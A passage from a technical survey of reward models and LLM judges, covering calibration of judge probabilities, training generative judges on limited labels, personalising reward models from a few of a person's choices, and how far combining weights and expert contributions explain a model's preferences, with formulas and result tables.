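Bridge starts with the probability that the judge gives to each possible verdict, for example 10% for A, 20% for a tie and 70% for B. It turns these into a single score, Z, which is higher the more the judge favours B. The human labels then determine how to translate Z into the probability of each human verdict:

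P(people prefer A) = σ(α₁ − Z/β)

P(people prefer B) = 1 − σ(α₂ − Z/β)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The cutoffs α₁ and α₂ determine how often people call a tie and whether they lean towards one position, and β corrects the judge's confidence. Suppose the cutoffs are −0.5 and 0.5 and the judge's score is 2. With β at 1, B has an 82% chance of winning. If the labels show the judge is overconfident and β should be 2, the chance falls to 62%.

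A correction with three parameters is easy to fit from a few dozen labels. But when a judge rates answers one at a time, the correction can't change their ranking, because the corrected score goes up whenever the original does. If the judge prefers long answers and the user prefers short ones, the correction will make the judge less confident, but it will still prefer the long ones.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with 20 to 320 labels on six judges, including GPT-4.1 and several small open models. They used one dataset of ratings of single answers and one of people's choices between two chatbots. On average, Bridge's correction improved both accuracy and the match between predicted probabilities and human verdicts. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also beat the uncorrected judges, and Bridge's advantage over it was clear only on the ratings. Putting labelled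 examples in the judge's prompt did poorly by comparison, which is some evidence for fitting a correction instead.

Bridge can also include features of the answers, such as length or the use of bold text, which makes it a form of reweighting with the judge's verdict as one of the inputs. On 5,000 chatbot comparisons, all six judges gave less credit for length and more for bold text than people did. This contradicts the common view that judges overrate long answers, so a standard length penalty would have moved these judges further from the human labels. Most of the improvement in these tests came from the basic correction rather than the extra features.

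The correction requires reliable probabilities, which a judge doesn't give after writing out its reasons. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore sampled 50 reasoned verdicts per case from the open models and counted how often each outcome occurred. This repeated sampling reduces the compute saved by not asking about several objectives separately.

### Training the judge on thousands of pairs

With thousands of labels, it becomes practical to train the judge itself. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, reduce the number of target labels this takes by first training on answers that have no labels. Their judge, GRAM, outputs only the letter of the better answer, without reasons. Its training has two stages:

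- The language model reads a prompt and learns to write two different answers to it. This stage uses 400,000 pairs of answers but ignores which one people preferred.
- The model then reads a prompt with two answers and learns to predict the letter of the preferred one, from the same 400,000 pairs with their labels.

In the second stage, the target is 90% for the preferred answer and 10% for the other instead of 100% and 0%. If g is the gap between the model's internal scores for the two letters, the loss works out to

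−log σ(g) + 0.1 × g

The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss, so this kind of judge learns from essentially the same rule as an ordinary reward model. The second part penalizes large gaps. The loss is lowest when g is about 2.2, which gives the preferred answer a 90% probability, and it rises if the judge is more confident than that.

Wang and colleagues trained several evaluators from Llama-3.1-8B on the same preferences. The training data came from Unified-Feedback, which is also one of the three test sets. The other two test sets come from different sources.

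| | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward model | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| The same, with an added text-generation task | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Generative judge, second stage only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The ordinary judge did worse than the single-score model on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data. The gap on familiar data is small for a test of 1,000 pairs, but the six-point gap on RewardBench is convincing, and a smaller language model showed the same pattern. These results favour a generative judge when the new task is unlike anything in the training data. They don't show whether it would also beat a multi-objective model, because the comparison didn't include one trained on the same data.

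Wang and colleagues adapted GRAM by training it further on labels for summaries. With 3,000 labels, it reached 75.6%, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on the full set of 92,000. They also report good results with 1,000 labels. These results depend partly on GRAM's earlier training on 400,000 general preferences.

Another of their experiments shows that unlabelled answers from the target task are useful. Each model learned from 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, after a first stage on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of different kinds:

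| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary reward model) | 56.5 |
| General, without summaries | 67.4 |
| General, including summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Using summaries instead of unrelated material raised accuracy by 7.3 points without additional labels. A team with a thousand labels and a large archive of prompts could have a language model write pairs of answers to those prompts and use them the same way. This doesn't work for fitting combining weights, which requires labelled pairs.

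### Making 3,000 labels go further

GRAM gets more out of a small set of labels by adding unlabelled text, while *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) does so by having the judge write several different assessments of each labelled pair.

The language model is first fine-tuned on examples of step-by-step reasoning. It then judges every labelled pair several times, with varied prompts and random settings, without seeing the label. Each assessment that matches the human label forms a training pair with each one that doesn't, so two right and three wrong assessments give six training pairs from a single label. The model learns to make the right assessment in each training pair more likely and the wrong one less likely.

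The training also takes account of the judge's confidence, which the method estimates from how predictable the model finds its own text. A right assessment gets a level of 2 if it is confident and 1 if it isn't, and a wrong one gets −2 or −1. The weight of a training pair is

log(1 + exp(α × difference in levels))

If α is 1, a pair of assessments, one right and one wrong, has a weight of about 4.0 when both are confident and about 2.1 when neither is. The judge therefore learns most from its confident mistakes.

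Zhao and colleagues trained their judge and two reward models, one with ArmoRM's design, on 3,000 pairs each, all starting from Llama-3-8B. For the medical test, the training data were 3,000 pairs of answers to patients' questions.

| | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward model | 61.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 68.0 |
| Reward model of ArmoRM's design | 62.8 | 50.1 | 52.6 | 66.0 |
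| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 65.0 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| GFRIEND | 80.4 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 83.0 |

GFRIEND beat both reward models by at least 15 points on every test. This appears to be strong evidence for training a judge when labels are limited, though there are two reasons to doubt the size of the gap. The single-score model did worse than guessing on two of the tests, which suggests a problem with its training or a mismatch between the labels. ArmoRM's design also depends on grades for each objective, but the general training data consisted of preferences, so the model lost the main benefit of having several heads.

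The contribution of each part of the method is also hard to explain. In a separate test, the full method scored 83.9%. Without the repeated assessments it scored 67.9%, and without the confidence weights it scored 66.2%, both below the single-score reward model's 68.5%. Neither part helped without the other, but together they added about 15 points. On the medical questions, prompted GPT-4o came within two points of the method without using any of the 3,000 labels, so a team that can use a strong commercial model may gain little from training a small one.

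### The missing comparison

The released ArmoRM scores 90.4 on RewardBench, while the version Zhao and colleagues trained on 3,000 pairs scores 62.8. The released model with refitted weights is therefore the one to compare with a judge.

An incomplete search found no study that refits ArmoRM or a similar model on target labels and compares it with a generative judge given the same labels. *JudgeProfile* comes close, showing that refitted weights can beat fine-tuning at 256 labels. But its objectives come from the judge's own comparisons, and ArmoRM's 19 heads may be more or less informative than those objectives.

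The experiment would need few resources. The 46,921 labelled pairs in *JudgeProfile* come from public datasets, and scoring every answer with ArmoRM would take about 94,000 passes, compared with 8.2 million calls to put one judge through all 87 comparisons. The experiment would have to exclude UltraFeedback and any other source that ArmoRM trained on, since good results there could come from memorized training data instead of the refitted weights.

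## Can a few of one person's choices fit a reward model to that person?

Ten to thirty of one person's choices can be enough to fit a reward model to that person if the model has already learned from many other people how tastes differ. This works well for simulated people. For real people, the gain in accuracy over a model of the average person ranges from less than one percentage point to about 5.5, depending on the method and the dataset.

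In *JudgeProfile*, reweighting 87 named objectives began to help reliably at 128 comparisons, more than most people would be willing to make. The methods below need fewer because they have less to learn about each person.

### Learning what people disagree about

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, independently proposed almost the same model. It gives an answer this score for person h:

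rₕ(x, y) = wₕ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wₕₖφₖ(x, y)

The features φ₁ to φₖ are numbers that a shared neural network calculates from the prompt x and the answer y. Only the weights differ from person to person. The reward is a weighted sum, as in a multi-objective model, but nobody chooses the objectives or grades answers on them.

The training data are ordinary preference pairs, each with an anonymous label for the rater who made the choice. If one rater keeps picking the shorter answer and another the longer one, a single-score model can only average the two. With separate weights for each rater, training can fit both by making one feature track length and giving it a negative weight for the first rater and a positive weight for the second. For a new person, the features stay fixed and logistic regression finds the weights from that person's choices.

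Learning the features and weights together is unstable, because the model multiplies one by the other and many poor combinations look acceptable early in training. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, therefore arranges the training choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to approximate the table with a few patterns, and starts training from those. This approach needs many people to judge the same pairs, which few public datasets offer, so most of the PReF experiments use simulated people.

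Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the number of raters affects training. They derive a limit on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss on new people. When there are many raters, the limit is roughly proportional to

√((V/n + B)/m)

where m is the number of raters and n is the number of choices from each. V measures how much the loss varies between one rater's choices, and B how much the average loss varies between raters. If V and B are both 1, 1,000 choices from 10 raters give 0.32, and 1,000 choices from 1,000 raters give 0.04. More choices from the same ten people would barely help, because B/m would stay the same.

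In practice, each rater still has to make several choices. If 100 people make one choice each and split evenly, they could be two camps with strong opposite tastes or 100 people with no preference. Only repeated choices by the same people can distinguish these cases.

### What an unnamed feature means

A feature in such a model needn't correspond to any single quality. Suppose φ₁ is length and φ₂ is formality, and someone's weights are 0.6 and −0.2. Another model could have the features φ₁ + φ₂ and φ₁ − φ₂, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Both models give every answer the same score, so no set of choices could show which is right. But the second model's weights are both positive, so their signs don't show that this person dislikes formality.

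Shenfeld and colleagues named their features after the model had learned them. They found the directions along which the answers' features varied most, then gave GPT-4 the answers at the two ends of each direction, and it proposed labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". Several labels closely matched the traits that the researchers had given their simulated people, so the features reflected real differences in the data. But the directions depend on which answers are analyzed, and each label is GPT-4's guess at what the answers have in common. Like HyRe's heads, the features have no names of their own, but they come from disagreements between people rather than from chance.

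### Thirty choices from a simulated person

Barreto and colleagues simulated people using 13 calculated properties of each answer, including its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person likes or dislikes each property and prefers the answer with the higher total score. This makes 8,192 possible people. The reward model learned its own features, usually 32, from simulated raters' choices on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, without access to the 13 properties.

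Thirty choices per person were enough to adapt this model well to 500 new people, and more choices helped only slightly. The model also stayed accurate when raters' tastes varied widely, while a model of the average rater got much worse.

Given ten choices from each new person, the adapted model predicted about 70% of their other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than guessing. The test suits the reward model unusually well, because the simulated people choose by a weighted sum, as the model assumes, and the model had trained on other people with tastes for the same 13 properties. The judges had to work out from ten examples that someone likes adverbs and dislikes synonyms. Real people's tastes are probably closer to those described in a language model's training data.

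Barreto and colleagues tested reweighting on an ordinary single-score reward model by refitting its last layer to each person's ten choices. The refitted model did no better than the original. When half the raters like a quality and half dislike it, training on their pooled choices does little to make a model represent that quality. ArmoRM may not have this problem, since its heads learned from separate grades for each objective.

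In a test closer to real preferences, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as stand-ins for people. They trained on all but one of the stand-ins and adapted to the remaining one with 50 choices. In most cases, their model matched or beat both the unadapted model and the refitted last layer. They kept only pairs on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so the result applies to questions that divide opinion.

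### Fifteen choices from a real person

After each choice a new person makes, PReF looks for the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given what the earlier choices have revealed about the person's weights. If the earlier pairs differed mainly in length, the next pair might differ in formality. In simulations, 15 pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. HyRe gained from a similar strategy only after ten labels, so careful selection may need a model whose features already reflect differences between people.

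Shenfeld and colleagues then tried PReF on 28 volunteers (a breakdown of the results covers 25), all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. The features came from 84 simulated people, each with two traits such as a liking for formal or humorous answers. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons set the volunteer's weights. In the remaining 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's ordinary reply and a personalised version. The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

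The result is encouraging, since GPT-4o's ordinary replies already reflect training on human preferences. However, the researchers made each personalised answer by having GPT-4o revise its reply in many styles, then picking the version that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. Some of the advantage could come from the revision, or from picking the best of many versions by any sensible standard. Picking from the same versions with an average person's weights would have shown how much the volunteer's own weights added. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

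A simpler way to personalise answers is to ask people what they want. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people from many countries, includes instructions that participants wrote for their ideal assistant. Answers that followed these instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers won 76.7% of the time with five choices per person and 80.2% with ten. Language models played the participants, making both the choices and the final judgements, so this is weaker evidence than the volunteer study.

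### A better starting point for the weights

With five or ten choices, a lot depends on where the weights start. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, introduced Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) in January 2026. It learns a starting point, w₀, from which a small adjustment should suit almost anyone:

w = w₀ − α × (gradient of the loss on the person's choices)

The gradient shows how each weight affects the Bradley–Terry loss, and α sets the size of the adjustment. During training, the program adjusts the weights for one person using a tenth of that person's choices and measures the loss on the rest. It then changes the starting weights w₀ and the features to lower that loss. People whose choices are hard to predict count for more, so that the starting point doesn't suit only the majority.

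Cai and colleagues tested MRM on two sets of real people's choices. PRISM had 1,287 participants with about six conversations each, and the Reddit data came from 40 annotators who compared summaries. To fit the weights for each new person, the researchers used half of that person's data in PRISM and 50 pairs in the Reddit data. The table gives accuracy on the new people's remaining choices, averaged over 20 random splits into known and new people.

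| | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, not retrained | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| One Bradley–Terry model for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| LoRe, which has weights for each person but no learned starting point | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| MRM | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| MRM on a newer base model | 65.2 | 69.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning what this group prefers on average, which raised accuracy by 4.7 points on PRISM. Fitting the model to each person added another 0.7 points. On Reddit, the gains were 5.2 and 1.2 points. The last row isn't a fair comparison with the others because its newer base model was already more accurate before any training.

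LoRe has the same weighted-sum form as PReF, but on PRISM it did worse than the single model used for everyone. Fitting a model to a few of a person's choices can therefore make it less accurate for that person. Removing the learned starting point from MRM lowered its PRISM accuracy to the same 63.1.

MRM needed only two features, and adding more made no noticeable difference. PReF's accuracy kept improving up to about six features when it had 40 choices from each simulated PRISM participant. Real people's choices may be too few and too inconsistent to support more than two features. For the tenth of new people on whom it did worst, MRM was only 37.9% accurate. Some of these low scores must be bad luck, because each person had so few test conversations, but for other people the average model may have been wrong in a way that a small adjustment couldn't fix.

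### Writing down what the person wants

A generative judge can instead describe the person in words. The judge trained in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes a short description based on some of the person's earlier choices. It uses the description to write a weighted rubric for the current prompt, then scores each answer against that rubric. The criteria can change with the situation, so the judge can favor brevity when the person is driving and more expressive answers when they are at home. A single set of weights on fixed features can't do this unless the features respond to the situation.

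Zhang and colleagues trained the judge first on examples written by a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning, and finally on increasingly difficult pairs. They tested it on choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from PRISM. An earlier team had selected the users whose choices seemed especially personal. All the evaluators in this table use Llama-3.1-8B.

| Evaluator | What it gets about the person | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
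|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Nothing | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Prompted judge | Earlier choices | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| Prompted judge that first writes a description and criteria | Earlier choices | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | Nothing | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Reward model with a written persona | A description based on earlier choices | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | Earlier choices | 72.7 | 65.3 |
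| P-GenRM, average of 24 scores | The same, plus choices by similar people | 75.9 | 68.1 |

P-GenRM beat the ordinary reward model by 5.5 and 2.0 points. But that model had learned only the whole population's preferences, so some of the lead comes from P-GenRM's access to the person's history. The reward model with a written persona is a fairer comparison, and P-GenRM beat it by 2.9 and 2.5 points. The lead on PRISM is more convincing because the Chatbot Arena scores have standard errors of about two points.

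The comparison also includes three reward models that adapt to a person's choices in other ways. GPO predicts a choice from numerical representations of earlier ones, VPL compresses the earlier choices into a hidden vector, and PAL describes a person through a few shared prototypes. All three scored at least five points below the ordinary reward model on both datasets. In the PRISM test by Cai and colleagues, GPO and VPL came within 0.2 points of the ordinary reward model. The two tests use different selections of PRISM data, so their scores needn't agree, but P-GenRM's lead over these versions is still only weak evidence that a written rubric works better than numerical weights. The comparison also leaves out PReF, LoRe and the reward features of Barreto and colleagues.

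P-GenRM relies heavily on the person's own history. When its scores were based only on eight similar people, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the ordinary reward model. Direct statements from the person also help. On a sample of PRISM, OpenAI's o3 model was right 62.4% of the time without personal information and 64.2% with the participant's written instructions. Adding the participant's ratings of what mattered to them and a description inferred by o3 raised this to 66.2%. An evaluator with numerical weights cannot directly use a written instruction.

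*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider gap between the two kinds of evaluator. Its judge reads a sample of someone's writing, reasons about its style, and scores how closely two new texts match it. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the right text 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 63% to 69% for three ordinary reward models of similar size.

Those general-purpose reward models had learned to recognise good answers, not to compare a text with a writing sample. A score for general quality is weak evidence of which of two competent texts a particular author wrote. PersRM-R1 had trained on about 17,200 examples of this task, though none came from the authors in the test. A reward model trained on the same examples, with the writing sample in its input, would have been a better baseline. Two judges without special training also did well. Qwen2.5-7B, PersRM-R1's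 base model, scored 72% to 78%, and Llama-3.1-70B scored about 94%.

PersRM-R1 is still useful evidence that a judge can infer a style from one example. But people don't always want to read what they would write themselves. Someone who sends terse emails may want long explanations from a chatbot.

### Matching answers to a profile

*Steerable Pluralism*, from the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, combines a judge with named objectives in a method called few-shot comparative regression. A language model uses scored examples in its prompt to compare the candidate answers on each objective and score them all. A program then picks the answer whose scores are nearest to the person's profile, a list of target scores.

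Suppose the profile is 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. Answer A scores 4 and 3, and answer B scores 3 and 1. If distance is the sum of the squared differences, A is at a distance of 4 and B at 1, so B ranks higher even though it is less helpful. The language model learns how to score verbosity from the examples in the prompt, but it can't learn from them how much verbosity this person wants, so the profile has to come from somewhere else.

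A person's choices could supply the profile of target scores. The difference between two answers' squared distances from the profile is a weighted sum of their score differences plus one extra term, the difference between their sums of squared scores. Logistic regression can therefore estimate the targets with only one more weight than ordinary reweighting. It could then detect a person's preference for answers of medium length.

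However, distance to an ideal point has done poorly with unnamed features. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of PAL that works this way. With ten choices per simulated person, its answers beat unpersonalised ones 59% of the time, compared with 83% for PReF. Named objectives might make the approach easier, because only the targets would have to be learned.

### Do the rankings hold on other datasets?

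The disagreement over GPO and VPL suggests that results depend on the data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, February 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets that differ greatly in how much there is to personalise.

| | "People" | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% disagree with the majority | How often each person agrees with the majority |
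|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

For people already in the training data, a shared reward model with a learned vector for each person came first on all three datasets, and a separate reward model for each person was generally second. On Reddit, where the annotators mostly agreed, nearly all the methods did about equally well. On the datasets with more disagreement, the gap between methods reached 36%. The worst method, a Llama-2-7B judge that was given the person's three most relevant earlier choices, did little better than guessing. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, so this result is no guide to how well current judges would do.

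New people are harder to fit, and Dong and colleagues tested them only on Personal-LLM, with 30, 100 or 300 choices each. GPO clearly did best, coming close to a separate reward model trained on all of a person's data, about 100,000 examples. Yet on P-SOUPS, GPO had failed to learn individual preferences even for known users, and in P-GenRM's comparison it did worse than a reward model given no information about the person. GPO's success with 30 choices may depend on Personal-LLM's users being reward models, whose preferences are always consistent and often similar to one another.

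So the methods rank differently for new people from study to study, and none of the eight is a factorised model like PReF. Someone choosing a method should first look at how much the people concerned disagree. If each of them agrees with the majority 85% of the time, as on Reddit, personalising a good model of the average person can improve it only a little.

Personalising a reward model can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a capable reward model on individual users' choices, its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench fell by up to 20% after training on P-SOUPS or Personal-LLM, but hardly changed after training on Reddit data. Refitting a few weights doesn't change the features, but it could still reduce the influence of safety if a person picked several risky answers. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can add hand-made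 features, such as safety, to the learned ones. A developer could then give safety the same weight for every user.

### What yes-or-no choices cannot reveal

Even with good features, many sets of weights fit a handful of choices. If the longer answer was also the more formal one in every pair, the choices can't show which quality the person cared about. PReF's way of selecting pairs helps with this. A choice also doesn't show how strong the preference was. Weights of 10 and −20 give the same winners as weights of 1 and −2, but they make close decisions look almost certain instead of uncertain.

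The time a person takes to choose could supply some of the missing information. Psychologists often model a decision as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold. If v is the strength of the preference and a is the threshold, then in suitable units

P(person picks the answer they prefer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Take a hasty person with v = 1 and a = 1, and a careful one with v = 0.5 and a = 2. Both pick their preferred answer 88% of the time, so their choices look the same. But the careful person takes four times as long, about 3.0 units compared with 0.76, which shows that their preference is weaker. For a single person with a steady threshold, each quick choice suggests a large difference between the answers and each slow one a small difference. Fifteen timed choices therefore contain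 more information than fifteen untimed ones.

This could explain why decision times helped in the simulations in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. But a simulated person's timing follows a rule. Real people take longer over long answers because there is more to read, and they also get distracted. Anyone using response times would at least have to correct for answer length.

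## Do the weights show why a model preferred an answer?

The weights show only part of the reason. A combining weight shows how much a difference on one objective would count, but the decision also depends on how far apart the two answers score on that objective. Multiplying the weight by this gap gives the objective's contribution, and the sum of the contributions determines exactly which answer wins. The contributions can still mislead, because a head named "correctness" may not measure correctness.

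### Finding a bias and correcting it

Wang, Xiong and colleagues argued that if people could see that 60% of a score came from length, they could change the weights so that the score depended only on helpfulness.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) gives an example of this kind of repair. Its method, Obj-Disco, describes what a language model favours as a short list of weighted objectives. For one model, the largest weight, 0.52, was on adding detail to descriptions of illegal activity. After the researchers patched the model, that objective disappeared from the list, and the largest weight, 0.39, was on being factually correct and avoiding private information. But the researchers used the same method to find the fault and check the repair, so they would have missed any remaining fault that the method can't detect.

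A percentage of a single score is hard to interpret because it depends on where each scale starts. If the length scale ran from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, length would make up a larger share of every score, but no ranking would change. Comparing two answers avoids this problem because equal amounts added to both scores cancel out.

### The largest weight may not decide

Suppose two answers are equally helpful but differ on correctness and safety:

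| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Answer A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.680 |
| Answer B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.745 |
| Contribution to A's lead | 0 | +0.015 | −0.08 | −0.065 |

B wins because of safety, which has the smallest weight. Helpfulness has the largest weight but contributes nothing, because the answers tie on it. Without the safety score, A would win by 0.015.

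The same applies to ArmoRM once the coefficients include its gate and verbosity correction. On the request for synonyms of "beautiful", its largest coefficient was on code complexity, but that would contribute to the preference only if the two answers differed in their code complexity scores.

Contributions explain only the last step, where the model adds up the scores. They show that the safety head scored B higher, but not what in B's text raised the score. *reward-lens* looked further back by splitting scores into the amounts added by each component of the network. It then replaced each component's output with the one from the other answer to measure how much the score depended on it. The ranking of components by amount added and the ranking by effect of replacement had an average correlation of −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM. In one Skywork-Reward example, the last layers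 added the most to the score, but replacing their outputs had almost no effect. Replacing the output of an early component changed the score by 30 units. The test used only three answer pairs per model, but it is a good reason not to treat the amount an internal component adds as its effect on the score.

### Contribution Contrast

Some reward models have several unnamed heads. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained 20 such heads, called experts, on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. A gating network sets the experts' weights for each prompt. The experts learn from ordinary preference pairs, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one does.

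An earlier method had a language model describe the prompts on which an expert had the most weight. That shows which prompts the expert handles, but not which answers it favours. Contribution Contrast uses each expert's contribution instead:

cₖ = πₖ(x) × [rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻)]

Here πₖ(x) is the expert's weight for prompt x, and the bracket is the difference between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers. For each expert, the method finds the ten pairs with the largest contributions in absolute value. GPT-5 reads these pairs, with a note of which answer the expert favoured, and describes what they have in common. On legal questions, one expert trained on Reddit data favours answers that cite statutes and give practical steps. But the experts don't always have distinct roles. On another dataset, GPT-5 described three of the 20 as favouring answers in exactly the requested format.

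The training loss combines the experts differently from the final score. If gₖ is the score difference in the bracket above, the loss for each pair is

−log[π₁σ(g₁) + … + π₂₀σ(g₂₀)]

The training loss converts each expert's score difference into a probability and averages the probabilities, whereas the final ranking averages the scores, so the two can favor different answers. Suppose one expert, with weight 0.7, scores A one point above B, and another, with weight 0.3, scores A three points below B. Their probabilities for A are 73% and 5%, which give a weighted average of 53%. But their weighted score differences are 0.7 and −0.9, so A's total is 0.2 lower and B wins. These contributions explain the ranking, but not the 53% that the training loss uses.

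Mixing probabilities gives each expert its own training signal, which encourages the experts to differ. Three other loss terms encourage the model to rely on a few experts for each decision, use the experts evenly across the data, and keep their patterns of contribution different.

### How faithful are the explanations?

Wang, Mu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the examples that represent an expert, using the same model and Reddit data. They checked how often the expert and the full model preferred the same answer, and how often removing the expert changed the winner.

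| Examples chosen by | Expert agrees with full model | Removal changes the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% |

Contributions beat routing weights by 15.6 points on agreement but did no better on removal. The agreement result is partly automatic, because an expert that contributes a lot to the total tends to favor the winning answer. Agreement can also be high because the experts are too similar. Without the three extra loss terms, it reached 99.8% because the experts had all learned nearly the same preferences, and removing one almost never changed the winner.

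Removing an expert is the stronger test because it measures the expert's effect on the decision. Even among pairs chosen by the expert's contribution, removing it changed the winner in fewer than one in ten, perhaps because the other experts usually agreed on those pairs.

The descriptions are also only moderately accurate. When a language model judged whether new examples fitted them, its judgements correlated at 0.42 with the experts' contributions on the Reddit data. The earlier method, on a model trained for it, reached 0.34. Five human annotators rated the new method's examples and descriptions highest, although they saw only five experts per method.

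### Different weights can fit the same choices

Even exact contributions can mislead if different weights fit the labels equally well. Suppose that in every labelled pair, the more helpful answer is also more correct by the same amount. Weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.1 on correctness then fit just as well as 0.1 and 0.8. If answer A leads by 0.2 on both objectives, its total lead is 0.18 with either set of weights. Helpfulness contributes 0.16 of that lead under the first set but only 0.02 under the second.

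The two sets of weights can rank new answers differently when one is more helpful but less correct. If answer A scores 0.3 higher than answer B on helpfulness and 0.3 lower on correctness, A wins by 0.21 under the first weights and loses by 0.21 under the second.

Some real objectives overlap almost completely. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the helpfulness and honesty grades in UltraFeedback, and about 0.87 between ArmoRM's scores for the same two qualities. The two correlations were measured on different answers, which may explain part of the difference, but ArmoRM's helpfulness and honesty heads appear to overlap more than the grades they were trained on.

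In linear regression with two objectives, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the variance of each fitted weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). The same is roughly true of logistic regression if ρ is the correlation between the score differences. The factor is 1.7 for a correlation of 0.64 and 4.1 for 0.87, so separating ArmoRM's helpfulness and honesty weights could take about four times as many labels as separating those of two uncorrelated objectives.

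Penalizing large weights makes the fit more stable, but the split of credit between helpfulness and honesty then depends on the penalty rather than on the person's choices. It helps more to label pairs in which one answer is more helpful and the other more honest. Without such pairs, it is safer to report the combined contribution of helpfulness and honesty.

### Does a correctness head measure correctness?

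A head learns to predict annotators' grades, and it can do that without detecting the quality they were grading. If confident, detailed answers are usually right, a correctness head can predict the grades well by using confidence and detail.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes a two-part test for generative judges that would also suit reward-model heads. A score should stay the same after an edit that preserves the quality being scored, and change after a small edit that alters that quality. For example, turning an answer into bullet points shouldn't affect its correctness score, but replacing a correct date with a wrong one should lower it. Both parts are necessary because a head that gives every answer the same score would pass the first, and one whose score changes after any edit could pass the second.

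Agreement with labels is a weaker test because, in the same paper, simple models that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

An incomplete search found no two-part test of ArmoRM's heads, but indirect evidence about similar models gives some reason to doubt that their heads measure distinct qualities. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark for personalised answers, tested QRM-Llama3.1-8B, which also has heads for HelpSteer2's five qualities. On one set of answer pairs, each head on its own picked the preferred answer 68% to 70% of the time. Heads that measured five distinct qualities would probably differ more in accuracy, though heads with similar accuracy may still pick different answers. On the easy pairs, the verbosity head picked the preferred answer 84% of the time, compared with 78% for the helpfulness head.

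Another problem is that HelpSteer2's coherence grades are noisy. *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single annotator's grades at only 0.26 for coherence, compared with 0.62 for helpfulness. The data also contain few incoherent answers, since the average coherence grade was 3.6 out of 4, according to Wang, Dong and colleagues. A head trained on these grades may learn little about coherence.

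A correction for length bias can also look more effective than it is. *RATE* (2024) compares two estimates of how a quality such as length affects a reward model's score. The naive one compares answers with the quality to answers without it, while the other tries to isolate the effect of the quality itself. The naive estimates of length's effect were much larger. With the better method, a reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it first seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity.

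Someone with forty target labels can edit ten answers by hand in both ways to check whether a head's score changes when it should. Reading the pairs on which the head contributes most would also help. If the correctness head's largest contributions come from pairs that differ mainly in length, its name is misleading.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (June 2026), Wang, Mu and colleagues directly tested whether interpretability worsens performance. They trained several models with the same design and data but different losses. The sparse version's loss has terms that concentrate each prompt's weight on a few experts, keep all the experts in use, and reduce the correlation between the experts' score differences.

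| | Accuracy, SHP | Accuracy, Preference-700K | Evenness of weights, SHP | Correlation between experts, SHP |
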